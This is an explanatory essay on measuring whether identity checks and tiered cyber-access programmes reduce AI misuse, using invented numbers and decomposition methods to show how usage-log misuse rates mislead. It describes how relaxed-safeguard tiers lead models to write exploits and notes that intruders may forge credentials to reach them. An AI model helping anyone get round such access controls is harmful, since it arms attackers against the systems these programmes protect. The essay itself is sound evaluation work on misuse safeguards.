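# Measuring the Effect of Identity Checks and Tiered Access on AI Misuse: Marginal Entrants and Selection Bias in Usage Logs

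## How identity checks and access tiers change who uses a model and how

Companies that run large AI models, including Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (ChatGPT), have long restricted what their models will do for any user, for example by training them to refuse requests for ransomware. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also expanded controls that depend on who the user is. An identity check requires users to prove who they are, usually with a passport or driving licence, before they can keep using an account or open a feature. An access tier gives a less restricted version of the model to users who pass a check and show that their work requires it. By June, the leading labs were converging on selective access for the models most capable in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

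A main purpose of these controls is to reduce misuse, meaning use of a model to do harm, such as breaking into someone else's computers. Whether they do so, and by how much, is hard to establish from the company's own record of misuse, which is the obvious evidence. An access policy changes both which people appear in that record and what they do, and a single misuse figure combines the two changes.

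### Three access programmes

Anthropic began checking the identity of some Claude users in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask for verification when someone accesses certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. The user presents a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A business also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Blurry photos and expired documents fail, though the user gets several attempts. Passing the check mostly lets the user keep the account or feature, and Anthropic may still ban a verified account for breaking its rules.

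Anthropic's privacy policy, in force from 8 July, drew attention because it mentions passports and facial geometry. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported a company spokesperson's explanation that the clause concerns a small subset of users whose accounts have been flagged but not banned, and that it gives them a way to appeal. People who meet the check in this way are already under suspicion, so those who give up at the prompt are probably not typical users. The check drives some people away compared with leaving flagged accounts alone, but lets some people stay compared with suspending every flagged account, so anyone making a claim about its effect needs to state which policy would otherwise have applied.

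OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. The same request could come from a programmer planning to fix the vulnerabilities or an intruder planning to exploit them, so a filter strict enough to stop the intruder also hinders the programmer. OpenAI therefore bases its decision about whether to help partly on who is making the request. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. A later post, OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, refers to thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organizations.

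The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they are at least 18 and have a paid plan. They must register a physical security key and verify their identity, but approval is not automatic, according to OpenAI's help page. Reviewers also weigh the intended use and the risk. Approved members get fewer refusals on several general-purpose models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for, adds specialised cyber models and covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Even after approval, the relaxed mode is off until an administrator or user turns it on, so the same person can send one request under ordinary safeguards and the next under relaxed ones.

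Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has the most finely graded rules of the three. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work for everyone outside the programme. Until October 2026 the programme had a single tier, which relaxed the safeguards on some Claude models for vetted teams. On 6 October Anthropic merged it with Project Glasswing, a separate scheme through which organizations that secure critical software had access to Claude Mythos, the company's most cyber-capable model family, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The programme now has three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

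| Tier | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations, with no default limit on users | Identity or business registration, a description of the security work, basic account security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a suspected vulnerability is real |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only, up to 75 users | Identity and account security, plus evidence of professional standing (such as certifications or accreditation) and an attestation that staff have passed background checks | Authorized penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and development of exploits |
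| Specialized Access | Organizations only, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems and an account of the work that Red Team Access still blocks, in a review that involves the US government | Testing of systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |

Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every tier. An applicant whom Anthropic turns down keeps access to the generally available models and can reapply after seven days. Someone who asks for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access gets the lower tier while the review continues. So a refusal does not end anyone's access to Claude, though an unresolved identity check may. An analyst has to decide at the outset whether "using the model" means using Claude at all or using it with relaxed safeguards, because refused applicants count as users only under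 the first definition.

### Two channels from policy to harm

Identity checks and access tiers deter some people from using a model and attract others. When a company announces a check, some people leave because they lack an acceptable document (Anthropic rejects student cards and digital driving licences), object to giving a contractor a face scan, or plan to do something they don't want linked to their name. Only the loss of the last group does much to reduce harm. Others apply and the company rejects them. The policy also attracts people who had little use for the model while it blocked their work. As some evidence of this, Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but attributes current delays to high demand. Most of these applicants are presumably truthful about their purposes. But a model with relaxed safeguards is also more useful to intruders, which gives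 them a reason to borrow or forge credentials that nobody would have bothered to forge for the ordinary version.

The part of the change in total harm that comes from people entering or leaving is the participation effect.

The rest comes from what people do once they have access, and the companies' own demonstrations suggest how much that changes. In one comparison from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a working exploit for a published vulnerability. With default access, the user gets a warning or a refusal and an offer of safer help. A verified user of the same model gets the exploit and a server to test it on, but the model declines a request to run it against a live target. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program for attacking live targets and uses it to break into a local test service.

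Three months later OpenAI measured the gap by counting how many advanced requests each configuration completed, including requests to bypass authentication and to chain several exploits together. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports completion rates of 1.5% for the general model GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary access, 2.0% for the same model under Daybreak Blue, and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red. Almost all of the increase on these requests therefore occurs at the upper tier. Blue members may find everyday defensive work much easier, but a study that pooled Blue and Red users would average two very different treatments.

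Fewer refusals allow a person who intends harm to get further in each session. Being identified should have the opposite effect, since someone who has shown the provider a passport has more to lose from a ban or a police inquiry. The net effect is an empirical question, and it may well differ between a salaried penetration tester and a person using a borrowed identity. The behaviour effect is the part of the change in total harm that comes from participating users acting differently, in response to both the altered safeguards and the knowledge of being identified.

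A provider can also shape behaviour by limiting what reaches the user. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest situation, where someone can try to steer the model towards a harmful purpose. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) therefore describes security products that run the model in the background and give customers only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. These customers benefit from the model but cannot prompt it for an exploit.

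None of these figures measures misuse. OpenAI's percentages describe what a model will answer in a test, not what verified users went on to do. The figure that accompanied Anthropic's October relaunch measures benefit. According to Claims Journal, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Both sets of figures help in judging whether a programme serves defenders, but misuse could have risen or fallen in either case.

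### Potential outcomes and the estimand

The effect of a policy is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Statisticians describe this in terms of potential outcomes. Each person has one potential outcome under the old policy and one under the new policy, but only one of them happens. If a security consultant joins after a tier opens, for example, no one can observe whether she would have joined anyway.

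Two pairs of quantities describe the two channels. Both are defined for a type, which is any group whose members respond to the policy in roughly the same way. The participation probability is the chance that a person of a given type uses the model, written p0 under the old policy and p1 under the new one. Harm per user, written y0 and y1, is the number of harmful sessions that a participating user of that type produces in a month. The types together make up the eligible population, which is everyone who could use the model.

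This example uses invented numbers, chosen more for easy arithmetic than for realism. It has 10,000 eligible people and a policy that combines an identity check with relaxed safeguards for those who pass.

| Type (invented) | People | p0 | p1 | y0 | y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary developers | 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Security professionals | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
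| People who intend harm | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 | 3 |

The check deters a few ordinary developers and most of the people who intend harm, while the relaxed safeguards attract security professionals. The people who intend harm and still get through do more damage each, because the model refuses them less. Each type's monthly harm is the number of people × participation probability × harm per user. For the people who intend harm, that is 1,000 × 0.30 × 2 = 600 harmful sessions under the old policy and 1,000 × 0.10 × 3 = 300 under the new one. Across all three types, the total falls from 650 to 396, so in this invented case the policy prevents 254 harmful sessions a month.

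The difference of 254 is the change in total harm across the eligible population. That change is one possible estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. People easily confuse an estimand with the method used to estimate it, such as comparing the months before and after a launch, which may or may not recover the change in total harm. Other estimands are just as legitimate. A team that runs the tier for security professionals might want to know how the policy changes harm per participating professional, which doubles in the invented example, from 0.05 to 0.10. One reader of the table could therefore report that the policy cut total harm by more than a third, and another that it doubled harm per person among its best-behaved new customers, without either making an arithmetic mistake.

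### What a usage log records

The provider has a usage log, a record of activity on its service, instead of this table. In simplified form, the log has one row per session, with the account, the time, the conversation or a summary of it, a flag if an automated classifier found the session suspicious, and any enforcement action, such as a warning or a ban. In its support instructions, OpenAI asks users who think a safeguard has wrongly blocked a request to send the exact message, the model, the product, the time and, if available, the request ID. This suggests that staff can look up single requests by these details.

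To calculate an observed misuse rate from its usage logs, a provider first runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to mark suspect sessions. Human reviewers may then confirm or dismiss each mark. By default, Anthropic makes such review, along with retention of members' data, a condition of its Cyber Verification Program. The provider divides the number of sessions it ends up treating as harmful over some period, such as a month, by the number of active users. Some analysts would instead divide flagged accounts by active accounts. This can give quite a different result, since an account with fifty harmful sessions adds fifty to the session count but one to the account count.

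Usage logs are less complete for some customers than for others. Some organizations have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their conversations. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of a system that flags misuse while the data stays in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

Suppose, generously, that monitoring in the invented example catches every harmful session and flags nothing else. Under the old policy, the provider would log 650 harmful sessions from 4,500 active users, an observed misuse rate of about 0.14 per user per month. The log doesn't record a user's type or intent. It also has no usage data for the other 5,500 eligible people or, once the new policy starts, for the developer who left at the identity prompt. Each type therefore counts in both the numerator and the denominator in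 proportion to its participation probability, so a policy that changes those probabilities can change the rate even if no user behaves differently.

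## Why the misuse rate before and after a policy is not its effect

An access policy can change the misuse rate and total harm by quite different amounts. This is easier to follow in a larger invented example with 1,000,000 eligible people of three types, because only one type does any harm. As before, the policy combines an identity check with relaxed safeguards for those who pass. Monitoring is again perfect, unlike any real monitoring.

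| Type (invented) | Eligible people | Participation, p0 → p1 | Active users | Monthly harm per user, y0 → y1 | Harmful sessions per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 900,000 | 50% → 40% | 450,000 → 360,000 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Security defenders | 90,000 | 40% → 60% | 36,000 → 54,000 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Malicious users | 10,000 | 50% → 20% | 5,000 → 2,000 | 2 → 3 | 10,000 → 6,000 |
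| All | 1,000,000 | 49.1% → 41.6% | 491,000 → 416,000 | 0.0204 → 0.0144 | 10,000 → 6,000 |

The harm per user in the last row is the observed misuse rate. It falls by 29%, while total harm falls by 40%. If the provider counted accounts with at least one harmful session instead of counting sessions, its misuse rate would fall by 53%. Each remaining malicious user does 50% more harm than before. A provider that reported the 29% would understate the reduction in harm, and it would be wrong to read the figure as users behaving better.

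The misuse rate can also change when harm does not. If the invented policy drove away the 90,000 ordinary users and did nothing else, the same 10,000 harmful sessions would come from 401,000 active users, and the rate would rise by 22%. The rate and harm can even move in opposite directions. If a clumsier invented check drove away a fifth of the malicious users but two-fifths of the ordinary ones, harm would fall by 20% while the misuse rate rose by 27%, so the policy would look like a failure.

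### Splitting the change in the rate

Deng (2025), in *Treatment effects at the margin*, shows how to split such a change when a policy alters both who takes part in something and the outcome for those who do. An example is a subsidy that leads more firms to hire and also affects the wages they pay. A firm without employees pays no wages, just as a person who never opens the model has no sessions, so the average wage and the misuse rate cover only participants.

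Deng's split has three parts. In the invented example, an analyst can get from the old rate to the new one by making one change at a time.

| Change (invented example) | Calculation | Resulting rate | Part of the total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the old policy | 10,000 / 491,000 | 0.0204 | |
| Reweighting: use the new number of active users | 10,000 / 416,000 | 0.0240 | +0.0037 |
| Selection: remove the harm of the 3,000 malicious users who left | 4,000 / 416,000 | 0.0096 | −0.0144 |
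| Behaviour: raise the remaining malicious users from 2 sessions to 3 | 6,000 / 416,000 | 0.0144 | +0.0048 |

The parts sum to −0.0059, the change in the rate. In general, let n be the number of eligible people of a type, let N0 and N1 be the numbers of active users under the old and new policies, and let Σ mean a sum over all types. Then:

- behaviour = Σ n × p1 × (y1 − y0) / N1
- selection = Σ n × (p1 − p0) × y0 / N1
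- reweighting = Σ n × p0 × y0 × (1/N1 − 1/N0)

Only the behaviour part measures a change in what users do, and here it is positive even though the rate falls. Deng treats the other two parts as biases because he wants to know how a policy affects the outcomes of those who take part. That label suits a study of wages better than a study of misuse, because getting malicious users to leave is a large part of the purpose of an identity check. A provider should therefore count the selection part as a real result of its policy, but not the reweighting part, which is positive only because the calculation divides the same 10,000 sessions among 75,000 fewer people.

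*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (Zhou, Janzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, used at Amazon to explain changes in measures such as revenue and average price. For a rate, the method splits the change into two parts. The behaviour part is the same as Deng's, +0.0048 in the invented example. The other part, −0.0108, is the sum of his selection and reweighting parts. The method also divides this second part among the groups by comparing the rate of each group that gained or lost share with the old average. The malicious users' smaller share accounts for −0.0106. Defenders and ordinary users never do any harm, but changes in their shares also move the misuse rate, with the defenders' larger share accounting for −0.0012 and the ordinary users' smaller share for +0.0010.

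The Belgian reform that inspired Deng's note is a real case in which an average and a total diverged. From January 2016, firms that hired their first employee were permanently exempt from social security contributions for that worker, which cut the cost of the first hire by 13% on average. Deng, Desiere and colleagues (2026), in *Subsidy for the First Hires and Firm Performance*, compared firms that first hired in the year before the announcement with firms that first hired in the year after the reform took effect. The number of new employers rose by 24%, but a year after hiring, their average turnover was 4.1% lower than that of the earlier group, and their average turnover per euro of wages was 9.7% lower.

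A tax cut is unlikely to make a given firm less productive. Deng and colleagues conclude that the subsidy mostly drew in weaker firms that would otherwise have gone on without staff, though they cannot tell which firms these were. Some of the change came from firms' behaviour, because the exemption covered only one worker and so gave new employers a reason to hire one full-timer instead of several part-timers. The number of firms multiplied by their average turnover was about 18% higher than before the reform, but much of that turnover was probably not new, since many of these firms had already traded for years without employees. Still, an official who looked only at the average would have concluded that the subsidy was harming the firms it supported, and the misuse rate can mislead in the same way because it is the same kind of average.

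### A double count in Deng's equation 5

Anyone who takes the formula from the main text of Deng's note will get the wrong answer. His equation 5 adds the reweighting part to a term that already contains it. That term compares two averages of the old harm per user, one over the people who use the model under the new policy and one over those who used it under the old. In the invented example it is 4,000/416,000 − 10,000/491,000, or −0.0108. This is selection and reweighting together. Equation 5 then adds reweighting again:

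0.0048 − 0.0108 + 0.0037 = −0.0023

The true change is −0.0059. The printed formula would therefore turn a 29% fall in the misuse rate into an 11% fall.

The derivation in Deng's appendix is correct. Equation 15 splits the change into the behaviour part and the combined term, and equations 16 and 17 divide the combined term into reweighting and selection. The mistake comes from adding one of these pieces to the whole combined term, which counts that piece twice. Equation 18, an alternative version that measures the behaviour part over the old users, has the same mistake. Its extra term is negative, and it gives −0.0081.

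Deng does not seem to have published a corrected version, but describes the work online as a preliminary note and promises a full draft. The error does not affect the note's main proposal, the marginality-weighted effect, which has its own formula. The error is also easy to catch, because the parts of a correct split always sum to the change in the logged rate.

### Splitting the change in total harm

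Total harm has no denominator, so it avoids the reweighting problem. In the invented example, the total falls by 4,000 harmful sessions a month. The 3,000 malicious users who left had each run 2 harmful sessions a month, so the participation effect is −6,000. The 2,000 who remain each run one more, so the behaviour effect is +2,000.

This calculation values the departures at the old harm per user. An analyst could equally use the new figure of 3. The participation effect is then −9,000, and the behaviour effect, which now covers all 5,000 original malicious users, is +5,000. Both versions sum to −4,000. Each effect differs by 3,000 sessions between the two versions, because each leaver would have added one extra session by staying and changing as the others did.

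Different fields use different conventions. Zhou and colleagues value a change in the number of units sold at the new price, which they consider the natural business reading. Demographers often follow Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 published a method for explaining why two populations have different death rates. Her two-part version averages the figures of both populations, as Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*. Her three-part version reports the overlap separately, as an interaction. The U.S. Census Bureau's manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* leaves out interactions because the results are then easier to interpret.

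| Convention (invented example) | Participation effect | Behaviour effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures at the old harm per user | −6,000 | +2,000 | |
| Departures at the new harm per user | −9,000 | +5,000 | |
| Average of the two periods | −7,500 | +3,500 | |
| Interaction reported separately | −6,000 | +5,000 | −3,000 |

Averaging is a compromise with a mathematical justification. *The groupwise decomposition* (Paglino, 2026) addresses a similar difficulty in calculating how much each part of a population contributes to a measure such as life expectancy, because a group's contribution depends on which other groups the calculation has already included. Averaging over the possible orders, with suitable weights, produces contributions that sum to the whole difference. However, Zhou and colleagues object that when the causes have a known order, the average includes orders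 that could not have happened.

The choice of comparison should depend on the decision the provider faces. Suppose for simplicity that the identity check affects only participation and the relaxed safeguards affect only behaviour. If a provider is going to relax its safeguards anyway, the relevant effect is that of adding the check, which in the invented example is 9,000 fewer harmful sessions. A provider that already has the check and is considering relaxing its safeguards should expect 2,000 more harmful sessions.

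If the aim is only to describe what happened, −6,000 and +2,000 are the better pair. When people leave, the total falls by the harm they were doing, which is measured at the old rate. People who enter did no harm through the model before they arrived, so the harm they add is measured at the new rate.

Even this pair depends on the assumption that, within a type, the malicious users who left had been as harmful as those who stayed. If the leavers had instead averaged only 1 harmful session each, the 2,000 who stayed must have accounted for the other 7,000 sessions under the old policy, or 3.5 each. They now average 3, so their behaviour would have improved. The participation effect would be −3,000 and the behaviour effect −1,000, with the same total and the same log. An analyst who compares averages within a broad type can therefore get the sign of the behaviour effect wrong.

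The logged totals are even less informative. In another invented case, all 5,000 malicious users stay and cut their harm from 2 sessions each to 1.2, while 75,000 harmless users leave. The provider again logs 416,000 active users and 6,000 harmful sessions, but now the participation effect is zero and the behaviour effect is −4,000. Although malicious users do all the harm, their number doesn't change, so it explains none of the fall. In the U.S. Census Bureau manual's example of the same point, race may strongly predict whether someone is poor, while a change in the racial make-up of the population does little to explain a change in the poverty rate.

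Counting the accounts with harmful sessions would help to separate these two cases, since the first would have about 5,000 such accounts and the second about 2,000. If a provider could sort its users into types, others could check its split without seeing any conversations. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that Kitagawa's method needs only the groups' proportions and rates, which can protect individuals' privacy. The hard part is sorting the users, because malicious users have a strong incentive to look like one of the other types.

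Even a correct split does not show which part of the policy caused each effect. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the standard business method failed when one cause influenced another, as when a change in price alters the number of units sold. The same problem arises with access policies. Relaxed safeguards change what people do with a model but also attract people to it, so some of the participation effect may come from the safeguards and some of the behaviour effect from the identity check. To measure the effect of the check alone, a provider would have to vary it while keeping the safeguards the same.

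### Changes that would have happened anyway

So far, the old and new figures in the invented example have described the same month with and without the policy. With real logs, we compare an earlier month with a later one, and other things change in between. The company may release a more capable model, gain millions of users or improve its monitoring. The difference between the two months then reflects these changes as well as the policy.

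Anthropic's enforcement figures show how large such changes can be. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (July 2026 update). Identity checks on Claude began in April 2026, during a half-year with almost eight times as many bans as the one before.

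That increase is very weak evidence of the checks' effect. Bans had already doubled between the two halves of 2025, before any checks began, and the last figure includes three months without them. The figures are counts, so growth in the number of users would raise them even if the misuse rate stayed the same. The stated grounds for enforcement also broadened. The 2025 edition cites violations of the company's usage policy, and both 2026 editions add its terms of service and its rules on supported regions.

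Many bans may have nothing to do with harm. According to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), the grounds for a ban include creating an account from an unsupported location and being under 18. A passport or driving licence can reveal a user's age and sometimes suggests where they live. An identity check could therefore increase bans of people who used Claude for homework without changing the number who use it to break into computers.

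## The marginal-entrant estimand and the assumptions it needs

A provider may want to know how an access policy changes the behaviour of the kinds of people it attracts or drives away. Deng proposed an estimand for this, the marginality-weighted effect, in the note that also contains the three-part split of a change in an average (also titled *Treatment effects for marginal decision-makers*, 2025). He plans to prove his estimator's statistical properties in a later version.

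### Wages that exist only if a firm hires

Deng developed the idea to analyze the Belgian payroll-tax exemption. Before 2016, a firm that hired its first employee could save at most €13,750 in contributions over 13 quarters, according to Deng and colleagues. A 2016 reform removed the cap and the time limit. Cockx and Desiere, in *Labour Costs and the Decision to Hire the First Employee*, found that the number of first-time employers rose by 31% immediately afterwards. They estimated that each 1% cut in the cost of the first employee raised the probability of hiring by about 2.4%.

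Deng wanted to know how the exemption changed wages, but a firm that hired only because of the exemption has no earlier wage to compare with the new one. Wages at firms that hired before the exemption are an imperfect substitute, because those firms were more productive on average and may have paid different wages for that reason.

In Deng's model, each firm has a type, its productivity, which determines both its probability of hiring and the wage it would pay. Researchers cannot observe the type directly. For an AI model, a person's type would include their profession, skill and intentions, and harm per user takes the place of the wage. The policy's effect on a type is y1 − y0, the change in its harm per user. To average this effect over all types, an analyst has to give each type a weight, w:

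average effect = Σ n × w × (y1 − y0) / Σ n × w

As before, n is the number of eligible people of a type. The choice of w determines whose behaviour the average describes. In the invented example with 1,000,000 eligible people, only the malicious users change their behaviour, from 2 harmful sessions a month to 3. Four choices of w still give quite different averages.

| Weight | Whose behaviour the average describes | Result (invented example) |
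|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone eligible, including people who never use the model | +0.0100 |
| p0 | People who use the model under the old policy | +0.0102 |
| p1 | People who use the model under the new policy | +0.0048 |
| p1 − p0 | Each type in proportion to the change in its participation | +0.0400 |

Deng considers the equally weighted average uninformative because a firm that would never hire counts as much as one that almost certainly would. That average also depends on whom the analyst counts as eligible. Adding a million people who would never use the model, and whose behaviour the policy would not affect, would halve the +0.0100 but not change the other three results.

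The averages weighted by p0 and p1 don't have this problem, and Deng accepts both as sensible estimands. The p1-weighted average is the behaviour part of his decomposition of the misuse rate. However, both averages give a lot of weight to people who would have used the model anyway.

The marginality-weighted effect is the fourth average. In the invented example, the policy removes 90,000 ordinary users and 3,000 malicious users and adds 18,000 defenders, a net loss of 75,000 users. Only malicious users change their behaviour, by one session each, so the marginality-weighted effect is (−3,000 × 1) / −75,000 = +0.04. Deng prefers this estimand because governments that subsidise hiring mainly want to know about the firms that respond. The idea has precedents in economics. Martinez-Iriarte and Sun's (2022) *Identification and Estimation of Unconditional Policy Effects of an Endogenous Binary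 Treatment*, for example, expresses a policy's effect as a weighted average over people who are indifferent about taking part.

### Objections to a marginal group

A simpler approach would sort firms into marginal firms, which hire only because of the subsidy, and inframarginal firms, which would hire anyway. In Deng's version, the researcher picks a threshold for the probability of hiring and counts a type as marginal if the policy moves it across the threshold. The first of his three objections is that nothing in the data or the model determines the threshold.

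In the invented example, the threshold determines which types of user are marginal. With a threshold of 30%, only malicious users are marginal, because their participation falls from 50% to 20% while the other types stay above 30%. Only defenders are marginal at 55%, and all three types are at 45%.

Deng also objects that a threshold imposes a sharp division on a gradual process. The exemption made every type of firm somewhat more likely to hire, and a firm just above the threshold hardly differs from one just below it.

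His most serious objection is that nobody can observe what the marginal firms would have paid without the subsidy, because they would not have hired. The same problem applies to access policies. If someone leaves at the identity prompt, we cannot learn from the log how that person would have behaved as a verified user.

A marginal entrant can be defined clearly without a threshold, as someone who uses the model only because of the policy, so the objections to the threshold don't apply to this definition, even though no one can tell which users these are. The objection about missing outcomes does apply, and Deng's own estimand avoids it only by changing the unit of analysis from the person to the type of person. If 20% of security professionals used the model before a tier opened and 60% do afterwards, the earlier 20% show how that type behaved under the old policy. The estimate then depends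 on the assumption that the newcomers would have behaved the same way.

In their study of firm performance, Deng and colleagues still use the two groups to estimate that marginal firms were about half as productive as inframarginal ones. To do so, they have to assume that the exemption did not affect the performance of inframarginal firms, which they consider unlikely to be exactly true.

### A three-step estimator

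Since types are unobservable, Deng replaces them with cells, which are groups of firms with the same recorded traits. For an access policy, a cell might consist of paying subscribers in one country who mostly write code. The estimator then has three steps:

1. For each cell, estimate the change in the participation probability, p1 − p0.
2. For each cell, subtract the average harm per user under the old policy from the average under the new one.
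3. Average the results of step 2, weighting each cell by its share of the eligible population multiplied by its change in participation.

The weights depend only on the change in participation, which is often easier to estimate than its level. Deng sees this as a practical advantage, and it would help a provider that doesn't know how many eligible people stay away. If the eligible population is the same in both periods, each cell's weight is proportional to the change in its number of active users, and a provider can count those users.

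The note lists three formal assumptions. One, measurability, is a technical condition that lets the analyst calculate averages within cells. The other two matter in practice. They require that people in the same cell be equally likely to take part, that participation move in the same direction in every cell, and that both periods draw on comparable populations.

Step 2 also needs some participants in every cell under both policies, which the note does not state. One of Deng's examples fails this condition. He imagines spaceships that let people migrate to Mars and asks how to measure their effect on life expectancy there. Without the spaceships nobody lives on Mars, so step 2 has no earlier figure to subtract. The same problem arises when a tier opens a model that nobody outside the company could use before. To get an estimate, the provider would have to define participation more broadly,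 for example as using any of its models.

Deng's study with Gert Bijnens of wages after the Belgian reform uses a different method. According to Deng's summary, they compared groups of firms that hired at different times, then, guided by a model of firm entry, dropped part of the sample to offset the change in composition. The estimates barely changed, and employees still received about a third of the tax cut. A change in composition may therefore cause little bias in a study of wages, which differ by modest amounts between firms. It is a harder problem in a study of misuse, because a small minority of users may do nearly all the harm.

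### People with the same recorded traits must be equally likely to take part

Deng's conditional independence assumption requires that participation is unrelated to type within a cell of people with the same recorded traits. Under each policy, everyone in the cell must have the same chance of using the model. The participants are then a fair sample of the cell in both periods, so a change in their average harm reflects a change in behaviour. Deng considers the assumption plausible for firms if the recorded traits are good proxies for productivity.

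An identity check that works as intended violates this assumption, because it deters a person who plans to break into a hospital's computers more than a person with the same job, country and subscription who has no such plan. The usage log does not record intent, so both people fall in the same cell, and the check changes the mix of people within it.

The invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. If the provider has no useful traits and puts everyone into a single cell, the cell's weight cancels from the numerator and denominator. The estimate is then the difference between the two misuse rates, 0.0144 − 0.0204, or about −0.006. This is the before-and-after comparison that the estimator was supposed to replace, and it has the wrong sign, because the true marginality-weighted effect is +0.04.

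More traits do not necessarily help. For example, the provider might be able to recognise security defenders, perhaps from their employers, but be unable to tell malicious users from ordinary ones.

| Cell (invented example) | Change in active users | Old rate → new rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and malicious users | −93,000 | 0.0220 → 0.0166 | −0.0054 |
| Security defenders | +18,000 | 0 → 0 | 0 |

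The estimate is now (−93,000 × −0.0054) / −75,000, or about −0.007, which is slightly further from the truth than before. The new trait separates two harmless types but leaves the malicious users in the same group as before. A trait reduces the error only if it helps separate people by the characteristic that makes them both more harmful and more likely to leave.

The provider can collect more informative traits through verification, such as professional certifications, but only from people who apply once the policy is in force. It cannot sort users from before the policy by certifications it had not asked them for.

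No analysis of the log can show that the assumption holds. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2026) studies a closely related assumption in experiments where an offer persuades only some people to accept a treatment. Its main application is an Oregon lottery that gave selected households the chance to apply for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Compliers, much like marginal entrants, are people who enrol only if they win. Principal ignorability is the assumption that compliers have the same average outcome as other people with the same recorded traits in the same observed group. For example, the group of winners who enrol includes both compliers and people who would have enrolled anyway. People with similar health records may face different barriers to care that the data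 do not capture, and these could affect both their enrolment and their mental health.

Park and colleagues therefore calculate how far the conclusion could change if the assumption were wrong. They cap how much a person's outcome can raise or lower the odds that the person is a complier. A cap of 1 means the outcome doesn't change the odds, so principal ignorability holds, while a cap of 2 means it can at most double or halve them. In the Oregon data, the effect on compliers' mental health could be zero even if the assumption is only modestly wrong.

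An effective identity check would need a much higher cap. In the invented example, 93,000 of the 491,000 original users leave, so the odds of leaving are about 0.23 to 1. Among malicious users, 3,000 leave and 2,000 stay, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. A record of harmful sessions therefore multiplies the odds of leaving by 6.4, and a cap of 2, even if chosen out of caution, would exclude the true answer.

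High caps produce wide but finite ranges. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and half of an observed group are compliers. A cap of 5 puts the compliers' average between 0.33 and 0.67. With no cap, it must still lie between 0.25 and 0.75, because it cannot be lower than the average of the group's lowest half or higher than the average of its highest half. A provider could report such a range with its estimate. If the range included zero, the provider could not tell whether behaviour had improved or worsened.

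### Participation must change in one direction

Deng requires participation to rise in every cell. This is reasonable for the Belgian exemption, since a cheaper first employee gives a firm no reason to avoid hiring. The formula works equally well if participation falls in every cell, because the minus signs in the numerator and denominator cancel. An identity check that offers users nothing in return might have this effect.

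Access tiers, however, usually attract some types and repel others. Some types then get a negative weight, and the average can become meaningless. A second invented example, with two groups of equal size, shows this.

| Group (invented) | Change in participation | Change in harm per user | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the tier repels | −0.4 | −0.02 | 4 |
| People the tier attracts | +0.3 | −0.01 | −3 |

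The marginality-weighted effect is

(−0.4 × −0.02 + 0.3 × −0.01) / (−0.4 + 0.3) = 0.005 / −0.1 = −0.05

Neither group's harm per user fell by more than 0.02, yet the average is a fall of 0.05. If the two groups swapped their behavioural changes, the average would be +0.02, which would look like a worsening even though both groups had improved. If the tier attracted as many people as it repelled, the denominator would be zero and the effect undefined.

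*Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands* (Poirier and Słoczyński, 2024) proves a general result that explains this failure. When effects can vary freely between groups, a weighted average is guaranteed to equal the average effect for some part of the population only if none of its weights is negative. An average with negative weights may still match some group's average effect by chance if it falls within the range of the individual effects. In the invented case, −0.05 is outside the range of effects, −0.02 to −0.01, so no group of users has that average effect.

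The larger invented example has the same flaw in a milder form. Its defenders have a weight of −0.24 because their participation rises while total participation falls. Their behaviour doesn't change, so they only make the denominator smaller. Without them, the effect would be 3,000/93,000, or +0.032, instead of +0.04.

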